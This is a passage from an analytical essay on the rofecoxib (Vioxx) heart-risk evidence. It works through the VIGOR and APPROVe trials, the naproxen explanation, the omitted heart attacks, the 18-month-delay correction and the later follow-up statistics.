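If rofecoxib's hazard stayed normal for 18 months and then rose, the early trials had almost no data from after the rise, because fewer than a quarter of the rofecoxib patients in the larger comparison remained after one year. Merck's results fit that possibility as well as they fit a constant hazard.

### The argument from person-time

Person-years add up quickly once a drug is on sale. Cremieux argues that for this reason people should worry less about new medicines causing harm years later. If a million people take a drug for a year, that is a million person-years, and if the drug does serious damage, some of those people should show it.

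His example is a data centre that installs 10,000 cooling fans and follows them for 18 months. The fans run for 96.2 million hours in total and 700 of them fail, a rate of 7.28 failures per million hours. If that rate stays constant, the average fan lasts about 137,000 hours, or more than 15 years. The data centre can estimate this in 18 months because some fans fail early.

For harms that almost never happen without the drug, Cremieux uses the "rule of three". If nobody has the illness in *N* person-years, the yearly risk is probably below 3/*N*. The rule works because, at a yearly risk *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is about e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. After a million person-years without a case, a yearly risk above three in a million is implausible.

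This argument is strong against one common fear, that a widely used drug will eventually cause severe illness in most of the people who take it. It is much weaker for a drug like rofecoxib, because the rule of three requires zero cases, or nearly zero. At the APPROVe placebo rate, a million person-years would include about 7,800 heart attacks and strokes without any drug. A doubled hazard would add another 7,800, but recognizing even that many extra injuries requires knowing how many to expect without the drug.

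In a randomised trial, the placebo group provides that figure. Among ordinary patients, researchers have to estimate it from people who did not take the drug and who may differ in many other ways. Kweder told the Senate that such studies are difficult for heart attacks and strokes because they must account for smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, aspirin use and other risk factors. Adding person-years does not correct for these differences. If users of a harmless drug are 30% more likely to have a heart attack because they are older and heavier, an uncorrected study will show a relative risk of about 1.3, and a bigger study will show the same false increase with a narrower confidence interval.

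The argument can also fail when the hazard rises over time. A reader of Cremieux's essay points out that 1,000 people who smoke for one year and 50 people who smoke for 20 years both provide 1,000 person-years, but the second group will have far more disease because the damage builds up. The fan calculation has the same weakness. If the bearings wear out after five years, the first 18 months could look the same as if they never wore out, and the estimate of 15 years would be badly wrong.

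Cremieux says in a footnote that a constant risk is not a critical assumption and that researchers do not always make it. That is true, since they can estimate the hazard separately for each period after people start a drug, but only for periods that some users have already reached. His better reply is that people vary, so a harm that usually takes ten years should appear in a few users much sooner. Those early cases should be easy to notice if the harm is a rare form of liver failure, but a few early heart attacks would be much harder to notice among thousands of ordinary ones.

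He also argues from past withdrawals that regulators remove bad drugs quickly. Of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999 and that had left the market by 2000, half left within two years of approval. But this count favours short delays, because it could include a drug approved in 1998 only if the drug was withdrawn within about two years. It also left out drugs whose harms nobody had yet detected, such as rofecoxib, which was still on sale in 2000.

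## The VIGOR trial and the naproxen explanation

A trial needs about 65 heart attacks and strokes to have a good chance of detecting a doubled risk. In VIGOR, the trial of stomach side effects that Merck began in January 1999, 64 patients had a confirmed thrombotic event, and clearly more of them were taking rofecoxib than naproxen. But no group took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether rofecoxib had caused the extra heart attacks or naproxen, the other painkiller, had prevented some.

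### What Merck tested

*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) describes a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. Of these, 4,047 were randomly assigned to take 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day and 4,029 to take 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Dummy pills hid which drug each person was taking. Four in five were women, and the average age was 58. The median follow-up was nine months and the longest was 13 months.

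The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest the FDA had approved for long-term use. This made the trial a demanding test of stomach safety, and it should also have made any harm to the heart easier to see. But the choice of patients made such harm harder to see, because Merck excluded anyone who needed aspirin and people who had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the past year or a stroke in the past two years.

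Berman quotes emails from February 1997 in which Merck scientists discussed the aspirin problem. Briggs Morrison warned that patients who could not take aspirin would have more clotting events, which would "kill the drug". Alise Reicin, who later co-wrote the VIGOR paper, suggested excluding people with heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

Rofecoxib and naproxen relieved arthritis equally well, but patients on rofecoxib had fewer confirmed stomach events, as Merck had hoped. They had 2.1 per 100 person-years, against 4.5 on naproxen. Doctors would need to treat 41 patients with rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year to prevent one such event.

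Qian Li, the FDA's statistical reviewer, describes the patients' other illnesses more fully in her *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*. The table combines her figures with the complete count of heart attacks from *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), which was published five years after the original paper.

| Patients with | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
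|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmed stomach event | 56 | 121 | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) |
| A serious one, such as a major bleed | 16 | 37 | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.78) |
| A confirmed thrombotic event | 45 | 19 | 2.37 (1.39 to 4.06) |
| A heart attack | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Heart failure | 19 | 9 | 2.11 (0.96 to 4.67) |
| High blood pressure that made them stop treatment | 28 | 6 | 4.67 (1.93 to 11.28) |
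| Any serious adverse event | 378 | 315 | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |

The rofecoxib group had 21 fewer patients with a serious stomach event than the naproxen group, but 26 more with a thrombotic event and 63 more with a serious adverse event of any kind. There were 22 deaths on rofecoxib and 15 on naproxen, too few to establish whether the death rates differed (the confidence interval for their ratio is roughly 0.76 to 2.83).

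VIGOR appears to have had a planned process for checking heart events, although Karha and Topol write that it had none. Bombardier and colleagues describe blinded committees that assessed these events, though for a later pooled analysis and not for a separate analysis of VIGOR. There may be better grounds for complaining that Merck narrowed what the committees checked. In a published exchange about *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, two of its authors, who had both worked for plaintiffs, allege that Merck removed 21 diagnoses, including heart failure, from the list of events to be checked in December 1999, while the trial was running. Li's figures suggest that this made little difference to the comparison between the drugs. When she counted every cardiovascular event that the trial's doctors considered serious, 111 patients on rofecoxib and 50 on naproxen had one, a risk ratio of 2.22.

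Doctors who read the paper saw much less than this. It gave the heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, and left out the wider count of thrombotic events. It did report that strokes and cardiovascular deaths were about equally common in the two groups. Berman also objects to how the paper expressed the ratios. It divided the rofecoxib rate by the naproxen rate for stomach events, which gave 0.5, but the naproxen rate by the rofecoxib rate for heart attacks, which gave 0.2. Someone skimming the abstract would see two ratios below 1, although the first favours rofecoxib and the second favours naproxen.

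### How protective would naproxen have to be?

Merck and the VIGOR paper attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the patients who took it. The idea had some basis, because naproxen blocks COX-1 as well as COX-2 and so can reduce the thromboxane that platelets release, much as aspirin does. The trial's planners had allowed for this possibility, which was one reason they had committees check the heart events.

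A placebo group would have settled the matter, but it would have meant asking people with rheumatoid arthritis to go without an NSAID for months. According to Berman, Merck's position was that the standard of care ruled this out. Without that group, VIGOR measured only a combination of two unknown effects:

observed ratio = (risk on rofecoxib ÷ risk on placebo) ÷ (risk on naproxen ÷ risk on placebo)

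The risk on placebo cancels out, so any value for it fits the trial. If rofecoxib has no effect on heart attacks, the first bracket is 1, and the second must be 1/5 to give the observed ratio of 5. Naproxen would then have to prevent 80% of heart attacks. For all thrombotic events, where the ratio is 2.37, it would have to prevent 58%.

Aspirin is a good comparison because it permanently blocks the same platelet enzyme. Berman cites an analysis of four trials in which aspirin reduced heart attacks by 30% and all cardiovascular events by 15%. To explain the VIGOR result, naproxen would need to be more than twice as effective as aspirin at preventing heart attacks and nearly four times as effective at preventing all thrombotic events, though the aspirin trials may not have counted exactly the same illnesses.

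Chance could have made the gap look larger than it is. If the true ratio for heart attacks were 1.68, the lower end of the confidence interval, naproxen would need to prevent 40% of heart attacks to explain the gap. For thrombotic events, the lower end is 1.39, and naproxen would need to prevent 28%. Both figures are still higher than aspirin's, though not by much for heart attacks.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the naproxen explanation depends on what the heart attack rate would have been on placebo. Patients had 7.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years on rofecoxib and 1.5 on naproxen. Each row of the next table assumes a different rate for similar people on placebo.

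| Heart attacks on placebo, per 1,000 person-years | Effect of rofecoxib | Effect of naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | None | Prevents 80% |
| 5.2 | Multiplies the risk by 1.4 | Prevents 72% |
| 2.1 | Multiplies the risk by 3.5 | Prevents 30%, like aspirin |
| 1.5 | Multiplies the risk by 5 | None |

VIGOR's results fit all four rows equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Karha and Topol compare patients on rofecoxib with placebo patients from several trials aimed at preventing first heart attacks, who had 5.2 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. The rate on rofecoxib was higher, and they treat this as evidence of harm.

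The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to. At the borrowed rate of 5.2 per 1,000, about 14 people in each VIGOR group would have had a heart attack without any drug. The rofecoxib group had 20, about 6 more, and the naproxen group had 4, about 10 fewer, so most of the gap would come from the low number in the naproxen group. The borrowed rate may be wrong for VIGOR, whose patients all had rheumatoid arthritis and were mostly women. Chance probably matters too, because four is a very small number. If naproxen prevented heart attacks as well as aspirin does, we would expect about 10 in its group, and four or fewer would occur about 3% of the time.

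Merck had a better argument for its explanation. At the FDA hearing in February 2001, Reicin said that the cardiovascular risk on rofecoxib was similar to the risk on placebo and on NSAIDs that do not have a strong effect on platelets. If the risk on rofecoxib was higher only in comparison with naproxen, naproxen may have lowered the risk. But the trials before approval had too few events in the placebo comparison to support this, and diclofenac may have raised the risk among patients on older NSAIDs. The average rofecoxib dose in those trials was also about half the dose in VIGOR, so a harm that grows with dose would have been harder to see.

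Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, doubted the naproxen explanation. On 9 March 2000, in emails that Berman quotes, he wrote that the heart events "are clearly there" and that they came from the drug's mechanism, as the company had feared. Four days later Reicin sent him the only study she could find of an NSAID that might protect the heart, but it concerned flurbiprofen, not naproxen. In January 2001, eight days before the hearing, Scolnick told Merck's chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen accounted for all of the difference. But in a press release, the company said that it "confirms favorable cardiovascular safety profile of Vioxx".

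Later research on naproxen gave the explanation only weak support. Karha and Topol report that Ray and colleagues confirmed only a mild protective effect among patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme. Karha and Topol add that, judging by the same patients and the large trial of lumiracoxib, naproxen may prevent clots better than ibuprofen. That would not show that naproxen is better than placebo, because ibuprofen may itself raise the risk. Mitchell and Kirkby doubt that naproxen is safer for the heart than celecoxib. If naproxen raises the risk even slightly, rofecoxib must have raised it by more than the fivefold difference in VIGOR suggests. The safety of the older drugs remained under review for years, and in February 2014 the FDA put the subject before its advisers again (*Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular thrombotic risk*, 2014).

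Rofecoxib most likely raised the risk of heart attacks, naproxen may have lowered it a little, and the naproxen group probably also had fewer heart attacks by chance. There were more thrombotic events than heart attacks, so chance affects their count less. If naproxen prevented 15% of thrombotic events, as aspirin does with cardiovascular events, rofecoxib's own relative risk would be 2.37 × 0.85, or about 2. The APPROVe trial later found nearly the same relative risk against placebo, at half the dose.

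### The heart attacks missing from the paper

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR paper on 23 November 2000. In December 2005, while lawsuits over rofecoxib were in the courts, the journal published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers a paper may be unreliable. In it, Curfman and colleagues, editors at the journal, wrote that the paper had omitted three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib, and gave the figures with and without those three.

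| Patients | Heart attacks in the paper's data (rofecoxib v naproxen) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Complete count | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 v 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20 v 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Should have been on aspirin | 8 v 0 | Infinite (1.65 upwards) | 8 v 0 | Infinite (1.66 upwards) |
| No such need for aspirin | 9 v 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12 v 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

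The problem was still visible in the incomplete data, which show more than four times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen. But omitting three heart attacks made the naproxen explanation a little easier to believe. With 17 heart attacks against 4, the lower end of the confidence interval for the ratio is 1.39. At that ratio, naproxen would need to prevent only 28% of heart attacks to explain the difference, which is within aspirin's range. With the three added, it would need to prevent 40%.

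The missing cases had a greater effect on a reassuring passage about aspirin. Bombardier and colleagues reported that 4% of the patients had a history, such as an earlier heart attack or angina, that would normally call for low-dose aspirin, but were not taking it. These patients accounted for 38% of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the difference in heart attacks between the two drugs was not statistically significant. A doctor could conclude that rofecoxib was safe for most patients and that the others only needed to take aspirin. After the trial, Merck changed the rules of its ongoing studies to allow low-dose aspirin.

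All three missing heart attacks were in patients who did not need aspirin. Curfman and colleagues say that leaving them out led to the misleading conclusion that the risk differed between these patients and those who needed aspirin. Their criticism is right, although the interval for patients who did not need aspirin still includes 1 after the correction. The paper's data included only 13 heart attacks among them, so a non-significant result was poor evidence of safety. Li's larger count of thrombotic events gave a relative risk of 1.89 for these patients, with an interval from 1.03 to 3.45. Adding aspirin would not have easily solved the problem, because aspirin can damage the stomach. Karha and Topol note that in a similar trial of celecoxib, patients who also took aspirin got no stomach benefit from the drug.

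The paper left out the three heart attacks because it counted heart attacks only up to 10 February 2000, although the trial continued into March. It counted stomach events for longer. The person-years confirm this. The paper reports 56 stomach events on rofecoxib, or about 2.08 per 100 person-years, which implies roughly 2,690 person-years of follow-up, close to the 2,698 for the whole trial. The heart attack data cover about 2,315 person-years, so the paper left out about 14% of the follow-up when counting heart attacks.

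An early cut-off need not favour either drug if researchers choose it before they know the results. Heart attacks on rofecoxib were also about as frequent in the last few weeks of VIGOR (three in 383 person-years) as before (17 in 2,315). But at least two authors knew of the three late heart attacks in time to include them. Curfman and colleagues cite a memo of 5 July 2000 showing that these authors knew four and a half months before publication, and at least two weeks before they submitted the first revision. The editors also found, from a computer disk, that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000.

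Eleven of the paper's thirteen authors replied in 2006. None of them worked for Merck, although Berman calls them Merck authors. He quotes their view that the three additional cases did not change the conclusions. That view was reasonable for the main result, since rofecoxib patients had far more heart attacks with or without those cases. It is a weaker defence of the passage about patients who did not need aspirin.

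In the exchange about *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer replied to critics that Merck had presented the later data publicly at the FDA hearing in February 2001, less than three months after the paper appeared. He also said that Curfman had admitted under oath to knowing about the data from an article published in August 2001, yet the journal waited to raise the matter until lawyers wanted to question its editors. The BMJ authors replied that the editors had known the data existed but had assumed they came too late for the paper. The editors learned only from the memo that the VIGOR researchers had the data before publication.

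Both sides are partly right. Merck did not conceal the three heart attacks from the FDA, and the journal could have asked for a correction in 2001. But doctors were far more likely to read the paper than the documents from an FDA hearing, and the authors left it uncorrected for five years. The journal also had a financial interest in the paper. Berman reports that it sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck, for an estimated $697,000 to $836,000. He also reports that Curfman acknowledged that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims.

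### The hearing in February 2001

At the hearing on 8 February 2001, Merck wanted the FDA to remove the stomach warning from rofecoxib's label. The FDA also asked its advisory committee how to weigh the stomach benefit against the heart risk, what to tell doctors about aspirin, and whether Merck should do more studies.

Li told the committee in her review that there was "clear evidence" that serious cardiovascular events were more common on rofecoxib than on naproxen. She also examined 12 safety measures that Merck had chosen before the trial. By her test, six were worse on rofecoxib and one was better. Because she was looking for possible problems, Li used a loose standard, which a measure would meet by chance one time in ten if the drugs did not differ. Chance alone would therefore produce only one or two such differences among 12 measures.

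She was also cautious about the stomach result. Naproxen is only one NSAID, and she did not think the result proved that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than all the others. In the trials before approval, patients on various older NSAIDs had 2.68 stomach events per 100 person-years, not much more than the 2.08 on rofecoxib in VIGOR. This comparison is rough because the patients and doses differed, but it raises the same difficulty as the heart attacks, which is that a trial against one drug cannot show how a new drug compares with other drugs or with no drug.

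The FDA's cardiology reviewer, Shari Targum, wrote that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's explanation. According to Berman, she also concluded that on cardiovascular grounds naproxen "would be the preferred drug". That conclusion holds whether naproxen prevents heart attacks or rofecoxib causes them, because either way the risk is higher on rofecoxib than on naproxen. The cause matters for someone whose alternative to rofecoxib is a different painkiller or none.

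The rheumatologist Maarten Boers later argued, in the exchange about *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, that placebo trials are a poor guide to practice because people with arthritis will usually take some NSAID anyway. If he is right, doctors should have given more weight to VIGOR's comparison of rofecoxib with naproxen.

Committee members spent much of the discussion on what caused the difference. The cardiologist Steven Nissen asked whether they were seeing a very low rate on naproxen or a very high one on rofecoxib. He thought naproxen's protection explained the difference "at least in part", and cited a recent aspirin trial as support. The acting chair, Nigel Harris, warned that this evidence was weaker than the rest of what the committee had. David Wofsy, a rheumatologist, noted that VIGOR's main purpose had been to study the stomach. He said of the need for more research that "further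 studies are always warranted", which gave the FDA little to act on.

The committee agreed that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than older NSAIDs, but the Pink Sheet reported that members suggested its lack of cardiovascular protection could offset this benefit. Committee member Allan Sampson asked whether a single label for all COX-2 inhibitors could summarise the large trials of rofecoxib and celecoxib. The committee advised the FDA to put both the stomach benefit and the heart findings on the label. It gave no firm advice on aspirin, and nobody proposed withdrawing the drug.

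Berman blames the committee for not demanding a trial of heart safety. He also notes that seven of the ten invited experts had declared interests in the companies concerned, but this is weak evidence of bias because he does not know what most of those interests were. His main criticism is stronger, because the members recognised that they could not tell whether rofecoxib harmed the heart or naproxen protected it, and the obvious next step was to recommend a study to find out. Nissen did so six months later, when he, Mukherjee and Topol reanalysed the VIGOR trial in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated with Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (2001) and called a trial of heart safety "mandatory".

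### What the 2002 label told doctors

Nearly two years passed between Merck's submission of the VIGOR results and the new label, and the FDA spent much of that time negotiating the wording with Merck. Meanwhile, Merck employees and two academic researchers published *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib* (2001), a pooled analysis that found no excess of events on rofecoxib and attributed the VIGOR result to naproxen. The journal accepted it one day after submission, Berman reports. But researchers who later pooled the placebo-controlled trials estimated that by April 2002 the data showed a 39% higher risk of clotting events or death on rofecoxib, according to Medical Xpress.

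The new label included the trial's stomach and heart findings, but Berman says Merck got the heart findings placed lower down. The label also carried the cautions Yates passed on to doctors, about patients with heart disease and long-term use of 50 mg. It called the significance of the heart findings "unknown".

That word was defensible only for the comparison with placebo. FDA reviewers had found that patients on rofecoxib had more than twice as many thrombotic events as patients on naproxen, and chance was unlikely to explain the difference. A doctor choosing between the two drugs could have used that finding without knowing what caused the difference. The warning about the 50 mg dose was sensible, but readers could have taken it to mean that 25 mg was safe, and VIGOR had not tested that dose. Merck was already testing 25 mg against placebo in the APPROVe trial.

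## The APPROVe trial and the disputed 18-month delay

In APPROVe, Merck's three-year trial against placebo, patients on rofecoxib had nearly twice as many thrombotic events as patients on placebo, which answered the question VIGOR had left open. The evidence for Merck's claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months was much weaker, and the journal that had published the claim withdrew it in 2006.

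### Design and main result

Bresalier and colleagues recruited patients at 108 centres in 29 countries between February 2000 and November 2001. All were at least 40 and had had at least one bowel polyp removed in the previous 12 weeks. The trial excluded people who expected to need an NSAID long-term, people with poorly controlled blood pressure and, like VIGOR, people with a recent heart attack or stroke. At first it also excluded anyone on low-dose aspirin. After VIGOR the researchers relaxed this rule, but they capped aspirin users at 20% of patients because aspirin may itself prevent polyps.

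Participants first took placebo tablets for six weeks, and only those who took at least 80% of them could continue. A computer then assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and 1,299 to an identical placebo. Their average age was 59, and 62% were men. Blinded committees checked the reported events, which doctors had planned from the start to monitor.

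The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months before its planned end.

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 3,059 | 3,327 | |
| Patients with a confirmed thrombotic event | 46 | 26 | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |
| In the heart | 31 | 12 | 2.80 (1.44 to 5.45) |
| In the brain | 15 | 7 | 2.32 (0.89 to 6.74) |
| Elsewhere in the body | 3 | 7 | 0.46 (0.08 to 2.03) |
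| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 | |

Most of the difference came from heart attacks (21 against 9) and strokes. The equal number of deaths, ten in each group, is not very reassuring because it is compatible with rofecoxib having any effect from more than halving the death rate to more than doubling it.

The results also bear on how rofecoxib causes harm. Among patients with a history of symptomatic artery disease, the relative risk was 9.59, compared with 1.58 among everyone else. This would fit a drug that mainly worsens clots in people already prone to them. But the confidence interval for the 9.59 figure runs from 1.36 to 416, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Aspirin did not clearly reduce the relative risk, though the trial had too few events to rule out a benefit.

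### Where the 18 months came from

Bresalier and colleagues plotted the share of each group with an event by each month of the trial. The two curves stayed close for about a year and a half and then moved apart. The researchers then divided the results at that point.

| Period | Events, rofecoxib v placebo | Events per 100 person-years, rofecoxib v placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
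|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 22 v 20 | 1.33 v 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19 to 36 | 24 v 6 | 1.71 v 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 v 26 | 1.50 v 0.78 | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

The counts for the first 18 months do look similar, but the confidence interval for that period extends to 2.15, so it includes 1.92, the relative risk for the whole trial. The data from those months are compatible with no added risk and also with a near doubling from the first day. By the formula used earlier, a trial needs about 74 events to detect a relative risk of 1.92 with 80% power. APPROVe had 42 in its first 18 months, so even if rofecoxib had nearly doubled the risk from the start, the trial would have had only about a 56% chance of detecting it by then.

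If the relative risk had been 1.92 throughout, then on average the 42 early events would have split 27 to 15 between rofecoxib and placebo, and the 30 later ones 19 to 11. The actual splits were 22 to 20 and 24 to 6. The rofecoxib group had about five fewer early events and about five more later events than expected.

Most of the increase in relative risk between the first half and the second came from a fall in the placebo group's event rate. The relative risk rose by a factor of about 3.8, but the event rate on rofecoxib rose by a factor of only 1.29, with a confidence interval (0.72 to 2.30) that easily includes no change. The placebo rate fell by about two thirds. If placebo patients had kept having events at their earlier rate, they would have had about 18 in the second half instead of 6, and the relative risk would have been about 1.5 instead of 4.45.

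Rofecoxib can't have lowered the rate in people who weren't taking it. People of about 60 should have slightly more heart attacks as they age, so a drop of two thirds is odd. Luck is one explanation, since six is a small number. Another is that the most vulnerable patients had already had an event or left the trial.

There is still a decent argument for taking the fall in the placebo group's rate seriously. A placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug. If the remaining patients in both groups were healthier, the rate on rofecoxib should have fallen too, and that it didn't could mean the drug was doing more harm than before. But this argument depends on only six events in the placebo group. If there had been 10 or 11, the apparent delay would have been much less pronounced.

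The choice of month 18 is also a problem. A simple comparison of the two relative risks gives a P value of about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time if the relative risk never changed. That calculation is valid only if the researchers chose month 18 in advance. Bresalier and colleagues described their comparison as post hoc (made after seeing the data), so the true chance is higher. They also used a narrower count of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, bleeding or unknown causes. On that count, there were 14 events with rofecoxib and 12 with placebo in the first 18 months, and 20 and 6 in the second. The same comparison then gives a P value of about 0.08, even with month 18 as the cut-off.

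### Two ways to measure time

The original paper also supported the delay with a formal test. Its main analysis used a Cox model, which assumes proportional hazards. Under this assumption, the hazards on rofecoxib and placebo may rise or fall during the trial, but their ratio stays the same.

To check the assumption, statisticians let the ratio depend on time:

hazard on rofecoxib ÷ hazard on placebo = exp(*b* + *c* × *g*(*t*))

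Here *t* is the time since treatment began, and *g*(*t*) is the scale on which the statistician measures it. If *c* is zero, the ratio is constant. The test calculates how often chance would produce a value of *c* at least as far from zero as the observed value if the ratio were constant.

The analysis plan specified a logarithmic time scale, on which the period from month 1 to month 6 is as long as the period from month 6 to month 36, because each is a sixfold increase. On a linear scale, the second period is six times as long. A test on the linear scale is therefore better than one on the logarithmic scale at detecting a ratio that changes late, but worse at detecting one that changes in the first few months.

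Bresalier and colleagues reported a P value of 0.01 and wrote that the test had used the logarithm of time, but it had used linear time. The planned test, which does use the logarithm of time, gives a P value of 0.07.

The mistake therefore moved the result across the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. That threshold is arbitrary, and a P value of 0.07 is still weak evidence that the ratio changed. But even a P value of 0.01 could not have established a safe period, because the test does not show what the ratio was at the start. A drug that raised the risk by half in the first months and quadrupled it in the third year would also give a low P value.

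### The correction

Merck found the error while reviewing early results from the patients' follow-up after treatment, according to The Pharma Letter. It announced the error on 30 May 2006, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction on 26 June. According to the new wording, quoted that day in the blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006), visual inspection "suggested" that the curves separated 18 months after the start, but the test over the full 36 months was not statistically significant. The journal deleted the statements in the abstract and discussion about an increase after 18 months.

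By then more than 10,000 lawsuits were pending, and CNNMoney's *Medical journal publishes Vioxx correction* (2006) calls the 18-month delay an important part of Merck's defence. Merck could argue that if rofecoxib was safe for the first 18 months, it could not have caused a heart attack in someone who had taken it for only six. But the previous month, a Texas jury had awarded $32 million to the family of a man who had taken the drug for less than a month, according to HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short Term Heart Risk* (2006).

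Merck continued to defend the 18-month delay. Peter Kim, the head of its research laboratories, said the correction did not change the trial's data or results. The data were indeed unchanged, but the dispute was over what they showed. A lawyer's blog post, *Fallout Continues over Vioxx/APPROVe Data and Corrections* (2006), quotes the company's case at length. Merck acknowledged that the primary method in its plan used the logarithm of time, but said the plan had also called for other statistical and graphical methods. It argued that linear time fitted the data better. It also pointed to the shape of the curves and to relative risks for successive six-month periods, which were lowest in the first three and highest in the last three.

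The three analyses are weaker evidence than they appear, because they all use the same 72 events and so can't confirm one another as three separate trials could. If the late drop in the placebo group was luck, it would have produced all three results. The pattern in the six-month periods is also not very surprising. If the relative risk never changed and chance affected each period equally, the three lowest values would fall in the first three periods one time in 20.

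An editor at the journal replied that the 100-page analysis plan did not mention a linear method, and that researchers cannot look at the data before deciding how to analyse them. This is the right objection to Merck's point about fit, because someone who sees curves separate late and then chooses a test that is good at detecting this will get a low P value too often.

The statistician Stephen Lagakos, who advised the journal, published a commentary alongside the correction. Its most important point for patients, quoted by Physician's First Watch, was that "one could not conclude from the data" that a shorter course of rofecoxib is safe. The journal had withdrawn the claim that the risk was delayed, but a P value of 0.07 does not show that there was no delay. Many people drew a stronger conclusion than the correction supported. The cardiologist Steven Nissen, a long-standing critic of Merck,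 told HealthDay that the article now said "there is no delay in the risk", and CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw* reported that the correction revealed a raised risk throughout treatment. Reuters came closer to the correction's text when it reported the view of the journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, that nobody could tell from the trial when the risk went up.

### Patients who stopped taking the tablets

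Merck's critics also objected that the original analysis counted events only during treatment and for 14 days after the last dose. It would have left out a heart attack that a patient had a month after stopping the tablets.

Such a rule makes sense if a drug's effect wears off within days, because events months later then have nothing to do with the drug, and including them makes the two groups look more alike than they should. The rule causes problems when the people who stop treatment differ from those who continue.

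In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are vulnerable and have heart attacks at a rate of 5 per 100 person-years, while the other 900 have them at a rate of 1. On placebo, the group would have 14 heart attacks in a year, or 1.4 per 100 person-years. A second, identical group takes a drug that raises the heart attack risk of anyone taking it by 40%, but also raises blood pressure so much in the 100 vulnerable people that they all stop in the first week. The 900 who continue have heart attacks at a rate of 1.4 per 100 person-years, the same as the placebo group. The drug looks harmless because the analysis no longer includes the people most likely to have a heart attack.

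Something like this, though much milder, may have happened in APPROVe. Before the trial ended, 32% of the rofecoxib group and 25% of the placebo group stopped treatment. The side effect that most often made people stop was high blood pressure, which led 25 patients on rofecoxib and 7 on placebo to quit. Swelling of the limbs led 7 on rofecoxib and 1 on placebo to quit. The difference arose early. By the end of the first year, 230 rofecoxib patients and 143 placebo patients were no longer being counted, a gap of 87. Eighteen months later the gap was 93.

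In May 2006 Merck gave the FDA new data that included events after treatment ended. With those events added, the curves for rofecoxib and placebo began to separate after about four months, according to HealthDay, although the early difference was not statistically significant. Two of the trial's investigators, Robert Bresalier and John Baron, attributed the change to the events that the 14-day rule had excluded. They said the added data had not been available when they published the original article.

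So the rule may have hidden some early harm, but it does not fully explain the delay. Patients who left in the first year were still missing in the third year, so the rule should have made rofecoxib look safer then too, yet that was when the relative risk was highest.

### The final analysis

Baron, Sandler and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, tried to follow everyone in the trial for at least a year after treatment ended, including those who had stopped early. They obtained information on heart attacks and strokes for 84% of the patients, and on deaths for 95%. Merck paid for the work, and two University of Wisconsin statisticians who had not been involved in the original trial took part in the analysis.

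Baron and colleagues used the narrower count of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from certain causes. In the rofecoxib group 59 patients had such an event, compared with 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (confidence interval 1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change substantially over time. They concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after treatment.

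MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports that the wider count of thrombotic events rose to 76 in the rofecoxib group and 46 in the placebo group, from 46 and 26 in the original analysis. The longer follow-up therefore added about 30 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo. These are the same counts as in the invented knee pill trial, and they are too few to show by themselves that the risk continued.

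A risk that lasts after treatment would suggest that rofecoxib did more than reduce the body's ability to limit clotting. But the increase in the year after treatment was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this is weak.

Reactions to the final analysis were again more confident than the researchers' own conclusions. 6abc's *Vioxx risk lingers after stopping drug* (2008) reports that Merck still insisted on a delay of about 18 months, while an editorial in the *Lancet*, which published the study, said there was no "latent period". The researchers had cautioned that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the risk began and ended.

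### Evidence from the first months of treatment

APPROVe also produced evidence that rofecoxib affected the heart and circulation long before month 18. The rise in heart failure began at about the fifth month and was based on 17 patients on rofecoxib and 4 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 4.61 (1.50 to 18.83). The correction left these figures unchanged but removed the sentence about heart failure from the abstract, probably because it contrasted heart failure with the supposed delay in clotting events. However, blinded committees had not checked these cases, and fluid retention could explain them without any clot.

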